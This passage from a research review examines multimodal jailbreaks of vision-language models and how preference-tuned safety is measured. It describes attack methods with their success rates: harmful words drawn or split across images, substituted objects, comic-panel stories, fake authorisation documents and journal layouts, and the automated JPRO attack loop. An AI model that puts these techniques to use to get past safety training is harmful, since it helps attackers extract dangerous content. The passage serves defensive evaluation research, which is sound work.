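| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 45.6 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 16.9 | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 86.2 | 29.5 | 35.6 | 49.1 |
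| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 | 87.4 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 11.3 |

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to pictures. The coded attacks clearly support this only for Claude Haiku 4.5. On the other five models, results for the drawn and typed codes differed by at most about eight points, so the code mattered much more than the picture. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were also two of the three models that judged the answers, so their own results are slightly less certain.

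### A picture of the subject

An attacker can generate an image of the dangerous object or activity and refer to it in the text only as the thing in the picture. The text lacks the words that would normally prompt a refusal, so the model has to recognise the danger from the image. Azulay and colleagues reran a simple version of this attack from MM-SafetyBench on the same six models. It worked on 6.3% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.6% to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.8% to GPT-5.2, but on 56.3% to Qwen3-VL-32B.

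Their own substitution attack hides the subject further. They generated a scene containing the harmful object, then replaced the object with a harmless one, such as a banana for a bomb, so that only the surroundings implied the original. In the text version, they replaced the harmful word with a harmless one in ordinary sentences. The image version was much more effective than the text version against Gemini 3.1 Pro and slightly more effective against the two Qwen models, but less effective against the other three. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 150 requests.

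Azulay and colleagues studied how a model recovers the hidden meaning by asking Qwen3-VL-8B to name the substituted object and reading out the highest-scoring word at each layer. Dangerous words scored highest in the layers that handle meaning, and the harmless word's score recovered only at the end. They suggest, on what they call preliminary evidence, that the model may recover the dangerous meaning after the stage that determines whether it refuses.

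Generated pictures often fail to show what the attacker intended. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dressed in Authority*, remade the MM-SafetyBench pictures with a stronger image generator and had GPT-4.1 check whether they conveyed the harmful meaning. GPT-4.1 rated 70.2% of them ambiguous. A low success rate can therefore result from bad pictures as well as good safety training. Azulay and colleagues also found that models often misunderstood their visual attacks, and warn that such attacks may become more effective as models interpret images better.

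### Meaning divided between picture and text

Sometimes the picture and the text each look harmless, and the harmful request appears only when the model combines them. Safety training that covers harmful text and harmful pictures separately may miss the combination, and so may a filter that checks each input on its own.

In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) tested image attacks on Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o, using 1,900 harmful prompts. In one attack, they removed the most harmful phrase from the typed request and drew it in the image. In another, called FigStep-Pro, they split the drawn phrase across separate parts of the image so that a text-reading filter would not find the whole phrase.

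Typed versions of the prompts rarely worked. FigStep-Pro succeeded up to 89% of the time against the Llama 4 models on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and up to 40.8% on a more general set. GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o were more resistant, with peaks of 17% to 24% on the same specialist questions. The judge, GPT-4.1, gave a final verdict only on whether an answer was appropriate, so it is unclear how much real help the answers gave. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, a security company with a commercial interest in such findings, so independent replication would be useful.

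In *Enhanced MLLM Black-Box Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2025), Zhong, Fok and Thing cut a generated picture containing a drawn keyword in half and asked the model to combine the halves. Their full method, which also changed the text and slightly altered the pictures, averaged a success rate above 70% on five open models. On GPT-4o it succeeded about 4.6 times as often as HADES, the older attack it builds on. But the method runs HADES first and tries the new inputs only on requests where HADES failed, so its combined success rate cannot fall below that of HADES alone.

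### Stories told in panels

Safety training may not catch a harmful request presented as part of a story, even though a fraudulent message written for a character, for example, would work just as well outside the story. Tan, Hu and Lee (2026), in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, placed each harmful goal in three-panel comics and asked the model to supply what the character had written or said. They tested 200 goals on 20 models and counted a goal as achieved if any of its comics worked.

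By that measure, the comics succeeded on 90.5% of goals for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, compared with 29.0% for plain typed requests. The figures were 39.0% and 6.5% for GPT-5.1, and 78.0% and 3.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Part of the increase comes from having several comics per goal, but the best single type still succeeded on 78.5% of goals for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 26.0% for GPT-5.1.

Putting words in a picture did not by itself produce this effect. When Tan and colleagues wrote the requests over unrelated images, the attacks succeeded at most 10.5% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 3.0% on GPT-5.1, less often than plain typed requests. When they wrote out the comics as text, the stories recovered much of the effect and, on some models, matched or exceeded the comics. They conclude that the story accounts for most of the effect and that the drawings add to it on some models.

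They also tried a typed jailbreak that explicitly discourages refusals. It worked on 61.5% of goals for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 21.0% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, while the comics worked on 92.0% and 90.5%. Google had evidently made the newer model more resistant to a familiar kind of text attack, but barely more resistant to the comics.

### A text jailbreak with a picture alongside

In the remaining type of attack, the whole request stays in the text and the picture only changes how it appears. Wang and colleagues measured this by using the same goals with different wordings and pictures. Wording mattered most, and changing the style of a request, for example from a system instruction to a story or an academic exercise, moved the average success rate by over 40 points.

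The effect of the picture was smaller and depended on what it showed:

| Accompanying picture | ASR by attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8 |
| Nature scene | 35.5 |
| Random noise | 35.5 |
| Blank | 37.0 |
| Dangerous context | 43.2 |
| Professional role | 43.6 |
| Identity credential | 45.2 |
| Authorisation document | 47.7 |

The noise here was not optimised, so this result does not conflict with the success of images optimised using gradients. The results suggest that models treated apparent permission as a reason to comply, although an attacker can easily invent an authorisation document. Safety training may not teach models that such a document makes the request no less harmful.

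The averages combine very different results for individual models. Across the whole benchmark, Wang and colleagues found an ASR of 2.2% for GPT-5, 9.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.4% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 judged its own answers, so its low figure needs confirmation from another judge.

Liu, Xu and colleagues found that signs of authority had a much larger effect. Their attack, which also draws on the earlier methods, started with ordinary photographs paired with harmful questions. They reworded each question as a neutral headline and placed it with the photograph in the layout of a journal, newspaper or official form. The typed prompt asked the model only to infer the document's content. On 2,500 pairs, the attack succeeded 69.2% of the time on GPT-4.1, 66.3% on GPT-4o, 68.4% on Qwen-VL-Max and 64.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 500 of these pairs, it raised the success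 rate from 5.4% to 61.2% on GPT-5.1, from 7.8% to 63.6% on Gemini 3 and from 18.6% to 60.2% on Grok 4.1.

Authority was only one cause of the attack's success. On GPT-4o, rewording the questions raised the average success rate from about 9% to 35%, and adding the layout and the new typed instruction raised it to 66%. The rewording also made the questions sound milder, so some of the gain may have come from making the requests less openly harmful. Logos clearly contributed, since removing them reduced success from 74.0% to 53.7% with *Nature* layouts and from 41.6% to 26.6% with *New York Times* layouts. Success also dropped substantially when Liu, Xu and colleagues removed every sign of authority and left only the words and photograph on a blank background.

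### Automating the search

A person designed each of these attacks and then applied it to many requests. An automated red-teaming loop also chooses between methods and revises failed attempts. An attacker model writes an input, the target answers it, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker then uses the score and the judge's comments to write a new input, and the loop repeats until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. The judge's score has the same role as the loss in a gradient attack, but it does not show which part of the input to change, so the attacker model has to guess.

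*JPRO* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2025) splits the attack among four components. A planner picks tactics from a library, such as role-play or dividing the meaning between picture and text, and produces five different plans for each request. An attacker, GPT-4.1, turns a plan into text and a description that an image generator uses to make a picture. A modifier compares the picture with the plan and has the picture edited if something is missing. A verifier, GPT-4o, then scores the target's answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and for relevance to the original request.

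Each plan gets up to seven conversation turns. JPRO restarts a plan if either score falls, and stops when an answer scores 5 on both scales. The relevance score keeps the conversation from drifting towards harmful answers unrelated to the request.

Zhou and colleagues tested JPRO on 2,000 requests from RedTeam-2K and 200 from HarmBench. The table gives the percentage of requests on which JPRO succeeded and the results for plain typed HarmBench requests.

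| Model | RedTeam-2K | HarmBench | HarmBench, typed plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.95 | 65.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.40 | 75.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.45 | 66.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.45 | 67.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.50 | 71.5 | 1.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 73.20 | 74.5 | 7.0 |

Most of this success came from searching over multiple plans and turns. With one plan and one turn, JPRO succeeded on 6.5% of the RedTeam-2K requests for GPT-4o, below FigStep's 13.85% on the same requests. Seven turns on a single plan raised the rate to 22.5%, and five plans with one turn each raised it to 15.45%. With five plans and seven turns, it reached 60.95%, but seven plans and eight turns added less than one percentage point. Without the verifier's guidance, the success rate was about 11 points lower, at 50.35%.

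The inputs that JPRO found also worked on other models. Zhou and colleagues took the most effective picture and text pairs from each of four models and sent them unchanged to the other three. Success rates ranged from 39.6% to 62.8%. Unlike the gradient-optimised images of Schaeffer and colleagues, a role-play scene has a meaning that any capable model can understand. However, choosing the best pairs in advance will have raised the transfer rates.

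GPT-4o also served as the final judge, so the loop revised its inputs to score well with the same model that later judged whether they had worked. Some of the measured success could therefore reflect GPT-4o's particular criteria for a harmful answer. Using a different judge, or having people read a sample of the answers, could check this.

### Automated and human red-teaming

Human red-teamers follow much the same loop, but use their own judgement to choose, score and revise the attacks. Zhou and colleagues modelled JPRO on human red-teamers but did not give a human team the same requests, so their results do not show whether JPRO or a human team finds more failures.

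Automation can cover far more requests. With five plans and seven turns, JPRO may collect up to 35 answers per request, or 70,000 for all of RedTeam-2K, before counting any restarts. On GPT-4o, it needed about 12 attempts per HarmBench request to find five clearly different attacks. But it starts from tactics that its developers took from earlier successful attacks, and Zhou and colleagues think this limited library is one reason larger budgets stopped helping. People thought of drawing a request as a picture or hiding a bomb behind a banana. A loop can combine and vary such ideas, but JPRO's results are weak evidence that it would find an entirely new one. *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026), which also uses language models to write and judge attacks, warns that these models can introduce bias and randomness, and does not claim to cover every harmful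 intent.

Automated attempts mostly require computing time and fees for the models involved, so a developer can repeat the same test after every round of preference tuning. People are slower, even if they only judge the answers. Gong and colleagues read 66,000 answers by hand. People still need to do some of this work because automatic judges make mistakes. Tan and colleagues had people label 2,869 answers and found the automatic judges notably less reliable on answers that were sensitive but harmless.

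Realism is harder to compare. A real attacker may upload their own photographs, give up after two refusals or keep trying for days. They can also notice when an answer sounds convincing but would not work. JPRO, by contrast, uses generated pictures and stops when a score reaches its maximum. Liu, Xu and colleagues made their test more realistic by using photographs from the web, but a model wrote the harmful questions, so the pairs of photographs and questions are still not a sample of actual misuse. Human testers may also be unrealistic, since someone paid to break a model may know far more about jailbreaks than an ordinary user. To estimate how often real attackers would succeed, researchers would need records of what people actually try.

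## How is a tuned model's resistance measured?

An attack success rate depends on the model, the requests, the attacker's budget and the judge. To measure the effect of preference tuning, a tester has to change only the tuning and hold everything else fixed.

### A fair comparison

The tester needs three versions of one model: the base model, a version after SFT and a version after preference tuning. Comparing the base with the preference-tuned version shows whether the whole procedure helped. Comparing the SFT version with the preference-tuned version shows whether the preferences mattered, since training on the preferred answers alone might have taught the model to refuse just as well. The tester should train both tuned versions on the same images, requests and preferred answers, and by about the same amount.

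Published comparisons do not always isolate the effect of preference tuning. In *Adversary-Aware DPO*, Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested all three versions of LLaVA-1.5 on the same 200 requests with the same judge. But they trained the DPO version for ten passes through the data and the SFT version for two, so some of DPO's advantage may come from longer training. In *Red Teaming Visual Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with an RLHF version whose name gives an image size of 224 pixels a side. Standard LLaVA-1.5 uses 336, so the two models differed in image resolution as well as in tuning.

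The attacker also has to create new attacks for each version, with the same number of gradient steps, restarts or queries. Replaying images made for the base model only tests whether they transfer to the tuned one. Extra training data alone made Schaeffer and colleagues' images less effective, so a replay could make any further training look like it improved safety.

Small differences in test settings can also change the ASR. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that the length at which testers cut off the answers could change it by up to 30% when the judge only looked for stock phrases, and they fixed the length at 512 tokens. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, put a short instruction to refuse harmful questions before each request, and the ASR of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 77% to 16% without any training. If only the tuned model receives such an instruction,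 the tester cannot tell whether the tuning or the instruction helped.

### What the test sets contain

Li and colleagues built RTVLM, a set of 5,200 image-question pairs, only 400 of which are jailbreaks. Another 1,800 test whether misleading text or pictures lead the model to a wrong answer, and 2,000 test for bias in what it writes about faces. The other 1,000 cover privacy, political and racial topics, and CAPTCHAs. A GPT-4 model scores each answer out of 10. The overall score averages ten columns of results, and only one is for jailbreaks, so a model's average could improve while the model becomes easier to jailbreak. RTVLM has no optimised images and does not report an attack success rate (ASR).

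AdvBench has 520 harmful instructions and no images, so it can test whether safety tuning on images also protects against harmful text requests, but it can't test resistance to attacks through images. Many of its requests are also of limited use to a real attacker. One of HarmBench's developers spent ten minutes on each of 20 sampled AdvBench requests and could answer half of them with a search engine.

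Papers on AdvBench often report a test with a "suffix", which can mean two things. In attacks such as GCG, a suffix is a string optimised against a model. In the SPA-VL evaluation, Zhang and colleagues added one fixed sentence to every request, telling the model to begin with an agreeable phrase. This raised the attack success rate (ASR) of the untuned Qwen-VL-Chat from 1.9% to 72.7%. A model that resists this sentence may still be vulnerable to an optimised suffix.

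MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. GPT-4 wrote the questions and picked out the key phrase in each. Liu, Zhu and colleagues then made 5,040 pairs by matching each question with three pictures: one generated from the phrase, one showing the phrase as text, and one combining the two. They discarded questions that GPT-4 answered precisely, which gives GPT-4 models an advantage. The pictures are also fixed, so the set does not test an attacker who optimises them against the model.

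Five of the scenarios measure something other than jailbreaking. On the two political ones, a model fails if it expresses an opinion. On law, finance and health, it fails unless it says that it isn't qualified and warns of the risks, so an ordinary answer to a health question can count as a successful attack. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) reports that some models fail in these five scenarios even when the question comes as text only. Averaging the published results for LLaVA-1.5-7B by group shows how much they affect the total:

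| Scenarios | ASR, text only (%) | ASR, combined picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight with openly harmful requests | 11 | 56 |
| Five on politics, law, finance and health | 88 | 99 |
| All thirteen | 41 | 72 |

The image made a large difference on openly harmful requests but little on the others, where the model was already failing. Tuning that taught a model to add disclaimers would lower the total without making the model harder to jailbreak.

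Zhang and colleagues measured 17% for the same base model with the same kind of picture, compared with 72% in the original paper. They probably used the benchmark's small version, which has 168 questions, and they used a different judge. A more lenient judge doesn't explain the gap well, because the two groups' figures on text-only questions were fairly close, at 35% and 41%. They also mention using the "MM-Safety Prompt" from the original paper. If this is the instruction to refuse, it could explain most of the gap, but they may mean the judge's prompt. MM-SafetyBench scores can therefore be compared within a paper, but often not between papers.

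Of HarmBench's 510 requests, 110 are multimodal. Each refers to something specific in a photograph, such as a particular lock, which makes it hard to answer with a search engine. The attacks on these requests include both optimised ones, such as PGD images and adversarial patches, and readable ones, such as words drawn in the picture. The main weaknesses of the multimodal set are that it is small and has no harmless requests. Results reported on HarmBench also don't always use this set. Weng and colleagues, for example, ran their white-box attacks on HarmBench's 200 standard text requests.

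MultiTrust is a broad set of trustworthiness tests for VLMs. Weng and colleagues used its jailbreak subset, which has three tasks, for their black-box tests. The first task uses known text jailbreaks rendered as images, the second uses a sample of existing attacks from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, and the third pairs typed jailbreaks with images related to the task. Since the inputs are fixed, a low score shows resistance to attacks that were already public. Good results on both MultiTrust and MM-SafetyBench also partly overlap, because the second task includes attacks from MM-SafetyBench.

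### How precise is a success rate?

The DPO-tuned LLaVA-1.5 of Weng and colleagues complied with 66 of 200 requests under one white-box attack, an ASR of 33%. Another 200 requests of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true rates that fit the result:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

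Here $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of requests and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $\hat{p} = 0.33$ and $n = 200$, the interval runs from about 27% to 40%.

A measured rate of zero also doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no successful attacks in $n$ independent requests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, so a model with 0 successful attacks in 200 may still have a true rate of about 1.5%. Many results for tuned models are in this range. On one part of MM-SafetyBench, Zhang and colleagues report 0.6% after DPO, which fits one harmful answer in 168. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.1% to 3.3%, so another method that scores 0% or 1.2% is not clearly better or worse.

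Testing both models on the same requests makes smaller differences detectable. Suppose the attack works on 40 of 200 requests before tuning and 28 after. The confidence intervals for the two success rates, 15% to 26% and 10% to 19%, overlap. But suppose 16 requests that worked before tuning failed afterward, and only 4 changed from failing to working. If tuning had no effect, each of those 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. Readers can't do this calculation when a paper reports only the two percentages.

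These intervals assume that every test is independent, but MM-SafetyBench's 5,040 pairs come from only 1,680 questions, and a model that answers a question when it is paired with one picture is likely to answer it when it is paired with another. If results within a question have a correlation of 0.5, the 5,040 pairs provide as much information as 2,520 independent ones. The intervals also describe only one trained model. Researchers would have to repeat the training with different random seeds to measure how much the tuning method's results vary.

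### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of working, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is $1 - (1-p)^k$:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A tuned model with an ASR of 1% can look safe when each request is tried only once, but an attacker who keeps retrying can still succeed most of the time.

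But attempts are often not independent. Mazeika and colleagues have the model always choose its most likely next token, so repeating an input gives the same answer. Requests also differ in difficulty. If 1% of requests always work and the rest never do, the ASR is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after a hundred. Whenever difficulty varies, putting the average rate into the formula overstates success over many attempts, as long as the attacker does not learn from failures.

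An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can succeed more often than the formula predicts, while differences in difficulty between requests lower the success rate. JPRO shows both effects. It succeeded on 6.5% of requests against GPT-4o with one attempt, which would become about 90% over 35 independent attempts. It reached only 61%, even with a verifier guiding it, so some requests must have been much harder than others. Testers can avoid estimating these rates by running many attempts and reporting the share of requests on which the attack succeeded after 1, 10 and 100.

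### Judge error

Suppose a judge recognises a fraction $s$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the harmless ones. If the true rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, a true fall from 60% to zero would be measured as a fall from 56% to 5%. False alarms matter most for a well-tuned model, because nearly all its answers are harmless. A tester who knows both error rates can calculate the true rate $p$ from the measured rate $m$ as $p = (m-f)/(s-f)$. But tuning changes the kind of answers a model gives, so error rates measured on the base model may not hold for the tuned one.

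Mazeika and colleagues tested judges on three difficult kinds of answer: refusals that turn into compliance, ordinary harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. AdvBench's method, which looks for stock refusal phrases, was right on 45%, 28% and 35%, respectively. It is especially unreliable when a model has learned to open with an apology, because it counts the answer as safe whatever follows. GPT-4 scored 89%, 100% and 79%, and a classifier that Mazeika and colleagues trained for this scored 96%, 98% and 93%.

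On ordinary answers, Mazeika and colleagues' classifier agreed with people 93% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4, but these figures cover only text requests. They also trained a second classifier for attackers to use during their search, so that attacks aren't optimized against the classifier that will score them. On a set of about 600 answers, the two classifiers made 41 and 51 errors, with 26 in common. Mazeika and colleagues consider this distinct enough, but unrelated errors would have coincided only a handful of times, so the classifiers can agree on an answer because both are wrong about it.

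Scores can also be wrong when the judge doesn't see the picture. Li and colleagues had people, GPT-4V and GPT-4 score answers from eight VLMs. GPT-4, which did not see the pictures, gave every model a higher score than people did. For VisualGLM, an early open model, people gave an average of 3.3 out of 10, GPT-4V gave 4.3 and GPT-4 gave 6.7. Agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.81 to 0.95 for GPT-4V and 0.67 to 0.81 for GPT-4. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement for both judges, because Li and colleagues first merged the scores into two bands, so a 6 and a 10 counted as agreement.

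Zhang and colleagues gave their MM-SafetyBench judge neither the image nor the question, though an answer such as "yes, the second one would work best" may be harmless or dangerous depending on both. They checked their judges against people and found at least 99% agreement on AdvBench and 98% on their own harm test, but did not check the MM-SafetyBench judge. AdvBench was also easy to judge, since the untuned model complied with nearly everything and the tuned one with nearly nothing. The harder cases in between include the sensitive but harmless answers that Tan and colleagues' judges had trouble with, which a model tuned to discuss a topic carefully may produce often.

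When a model partly complies, the tester must decide what counts as harm. Under HarmBench's rules, an answer with warnings is still a success if it does what the attacker asked, while a vague or very short one is not. Code with errors counts if it is a clear attempt at the task. This separates compliance from ability, which suits a study of preference tuning. But the resulting ASR overstates what an attacker gains from a weak model, and half a recipe can count as either a full success or a failure, depending on the judge's threshold. A graded score alongside the ASR would show whether tuning made harmful answers less frequent or just less complete.

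### Low success for the wrong reasons

A model can have a low ASR because it cannot read the request. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that some models misread the words in the picture, described the picture instead of answering, or gave too little information to be useful, and all of these responses count as safe. They therefore also measured the refusal rate, the share of answers that begin by declining. A model that resists attacks should have a low ASR and a high refusal rate. IDEFICS, an open VLM, had a low ASR because it wrote irrelevant text. None of the 12 models they tested did well on both measures.

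Tuning can weaken a model's ability to read text in images. On OCRBench, which tests this ability, LLaVA-1.6 fell from 500 correct answers out of 1,000 to 433 after adversary-aware DPO, so a small part of its resistance to requests written in images could come from poor reading. To check this, a tester can ask the model to copy out the words in each image and calculate the ASR only on the images it read correctly.

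Over-refusal is hard to spot because it raises the refusal rate and lowers the attack success rate, just as good safety training does. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. To detect over-refusal, testers need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a photograph of a bleach bottle with a question about what its warning label means.

Some test sets include both safe and unsafe cases. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) has 1,960 pairs of a picture and a request, half from safe situations and half from unsafe ones. A model that always refuses should get only half of them right, but so should a model that never refuses, so a single accuracy figure can't distinguish the two. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) tests for these failures separately. One subset pairs pictures and texts that are harmless alone but unsafe together, and another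 measures oversensitivity.

Most papers on tuning rely instead on general ability tests. Zhang and colleagues ran eight, and Weng and colleagues ran four. These test whether the model can still read, count and describe, but a model could score as well as before on all of them and still refuse to discuss the bleach. Weng and colleagues also used one of their four, MM-Vet, to measure a false harm rate, the share of ordinary questions that the model treated as harmful. They used that rate to choose how much weight training should give to harmless tasks, and then reported MM-Vet scores. Using a separate set of questions to choose the weight would have kept those scores independent of the choice.

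Helpfulness also needs its own comparison. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4V compare the tuned model's answers with GPT-4V's own, counting only questions on which both answers were safe. This comparison is useful because a bare refusal would usually lose. But GPT-4V was judging its own answers, and Zhang and colleagues noticed that it tended to rate its own answer higher when the two were equally helpful.

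### When training and test share a source

A model may do well on a test because it saw very similar requests in training. If 30% of the test requests have close copies in the training data and never succeed, while the rest succeed 20% of the time, the measured attack success rate is 14%. The tester would underestimate how often new requests succeed.

HarmBench's developers set aside 100 requests for development and forbid tuning on the other 410. Only 20 of the 110 multimodal requests are in the development set. Weng and colleagues trained on 80 multimodal pairs, so at least 60 must have come from the test set. They ran their white-box tests on text requests, which avoids testing on direct copies of the training requests, but both groups of requests come from the same collection and cover similar harms. Zhang and colleagues' harm test is more closely linked to their training data, because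 the same process produced both. They also used the same classifier, MD-Judge, to rate answers when building the training pairs and to identify unsafe answers in the test.

Training and test data can also overlap unintentionally, because researchers reuse each other's material. *SGM* (2025) keeps the pictures from MM-SafetyBench and adds new toxic and harmless answers to make a dataset of 2,360 pairs. A model trained on this dataset and then tested on MM-SafetyBench would be tested on pictures from its training data. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (October 2026) introduced a test of 400 pairs that takes many of its questions from MM-SafetyBench and FigStep and pairs them with new photographs. A model may already have learned to refuse those questions.

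Searching for near-identical text and images catches direct copies but not a shared style, which is likely when the same kind of model writes both sets of questions. A stricter test leaves whole types of harm or attack out of training and measures the ASR on those. When Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on part of RTVLM, its score rose by 10% on the rest of RTVLM and by 13% on a separate hallucination test. The second gain is better evidence that the model had learned something general, but neither gain shows that it became harder to jailbreak.

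## How much does ordinary preference tuning reduce attack success?

On fixed sets of attacks, ordinary preference tuning can bring a weak VLM's attack success rate (ASR) close to zero. "Ordinary" means that the developer tunes the model on harmful questions about normal pictures and does not attack it during training. The clearest example is LLaVA-1.5-7B, which Zhang and colleagues tuned on the SPA-VL safety dataset. Its average ASR on MM-SafetyBench fell from 20.54% to 0.60% with DPO and 0.45% with PPO.

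### How Zhang and colleagues made the training pairs

Zhang and colleagues listed 53 kinds of harm, including disinformation and psychological manipulation. They searched LAION-5B, a very large public collection of web images, using six keywords for each. They discarded small images and any in which text-recognition software found more than five words. This left 31,894 images for training.

Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision captioned each picture and wrote an easy question about it. Gemini 1.0 Pro then rewrote each question as a harder question and as a statement. Gemini doesn't normally write harmful requests, so the researchers jailbroke it for this step. They ended up with 93,258 training questions, about three per picture. An automatic classifier rated roughly half of them unsafe.

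Twelve models answered the questions, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 4% for QwenVL-Chat to 49% for a jailbroken Gemini. Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by this share and built each preference pair from answers in two different groups. They told GPT-4V to choose the less harmful answer, and to consider helpfulness only if the two were equally harmless. The preferred answers were about a fifth longer than the rejected ones on average, so the tuned model was not simply learning to give short refusals.

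### The main results

The table shows the percentage of harmful answers. The "agreeable opening" is the fixed sentence added to AdvBench requests. HarmEval is a 265-question harm test that Zhang and colleagues made.

| Test | Before tuning | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, text only | 34.52 | 0 | 0.60 |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated picture | 7.74 | 0.60 | 0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, drawn phrase | 22.62 | 0.60 | 0 |
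| MM-SafetyBench, picture and phrase | 17.26 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| MM-SafetyBench, average | 20.54 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| AdvBench, plain | 98.08 | 0 | 0.19 |
| AdvBench, agreeable opening | 99.81 | 0 | 2.12 |
| HarmEval | 44.15 | 0 | 0 |

The model learned to resist drawn phrases even though it probably saw few requests written in pictures during training, because the researchers had removed pictures with more than a few words from the data. It may have learned to recognise a harmful request whether it appears as text or in a picture. It may also have become more cautious about everything, which results on MM-SafetyBench cannot rule out because the benchmark has no harmless requests.

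The PPO figures in the table come from the run on all the training data, but the DPO figures match a run on about 30,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe the two models as their safest, so they appear to have chosen them by their test results. With DPO on all the data, 1.49% of answers on MM-SafetyBench were harmful. If each of the benchmark's four parts has 168 prompts, that is 10 out of 672, compared with 4 for the smaller run, and chance could easily explain the difference.

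The study compared the tuned models with the original LLaVA-1.5 and a range of other models, but not with a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred answers. The results therefore show that the whole procedure worked, but not how much the preferences contributed.

On AdvBench with the agreeable opening, the attack success rate was 0% for the DPO model and 6.5% for GPT-4. This is weak evidence that a research model with 7 billion parameters had become safer than GPT-4. It mostly shows that it is easy to train a model to resist one fixed sentence.

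### How much data, and what kind?

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different amounts of data. The table gives the ASR in per cent on MM-SafetyBench and on AdvBench with the agreeable opening.

| Training pairs | DPO, MM-SafetyBench | DPO, AdvBench | PPO, MM-SafetyBench | PPO, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.94 | 99.62 | 19.94 | 98.85 |
| 1,000 | 18.75 | 96.73 | 18.75 | 98.46 |
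| 5,000 | 4.46 | 40.00 | 10.27 | 85.77 |
| 10,000 | 2.53 | 6.54 | 4.32 | 17.50 |
| 30,000 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.74 | 3.27 |
| 90,000 | 1.49 | 0 | 0.45 | 2.12 |

Almost all of the improvement comes between 1,000 and 30,000 pairs. But every run made a single pass through its data in batches of eight, so the model was updated about 125 times with 1,000 pairs and 3,750 times with 30,000. The small runs may have failed because they had too few updates rather than too little data. Training on the small datasets for as many updates as the large ones would test this.

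Helpfulness also improved with more data. When compared with GPT-4V's own answers on helpfulness, the PPO model won 19% of the time after 100 pairs and 71% after the full set. The DPO model went from 24% to 51%. In the published examples, the DPO model tends to just decline, while the PPO model also suggests harmless alternatives. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a separate reward model makes it easier to pursue safety and helpfulness together, but they did not test this.

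The choice of answers made a large difference. With about 10,000 pairs and DPO, the ASR on AdvBench with the agreeable opening was:

- 65.4% when the answers came from the three safest models
- 60.8% when they came from the five least safe
- 35.0% when they came from five relatively safe models
- 6.5% when they came from all twelve

DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers. If both are safe, the model learns little about what to avoid, and if both are harmful, it has no good answer to move towards. The researchers explain the result the same way. However, the pools differed in how many models they contained as well as in how safe those models were, so variety of style could account for part of the gain.

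The effect of question type is less clear. On the same AdvBench test, training on easy questions alone left an ASR of 24.0%, compared with 11.5% for hard questions, 5.0% for hard statements and 6.5% for a mixture. Zhang and colleagues conclude that mixing the types is best, mainly because it gave the lowest average on MM-SafetyBench, 2.5% compared with 3.7% to 3.9% for the others, but the difference is only eight or nine answers out of 672. The paper's figures also vary by more than this for what appears to be the same run on 10,000 mixed pairs, with an ASR on plain AdvBench of 5.77% in one table and 0.58% in two others.

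Training the projection layer along with the language model had little effect on the number of harmful answers, but it made the PPO model's answers less harmful in GPT-4V's direct comparison with the base model. On a scale where 50 means no change and 0 means that GPT-4V always found the tuned answer less harmful, the PPO model scored 10.9 with the layer trained and 19.3 without it. For DPO, the scores were 13.6 and 14.2.

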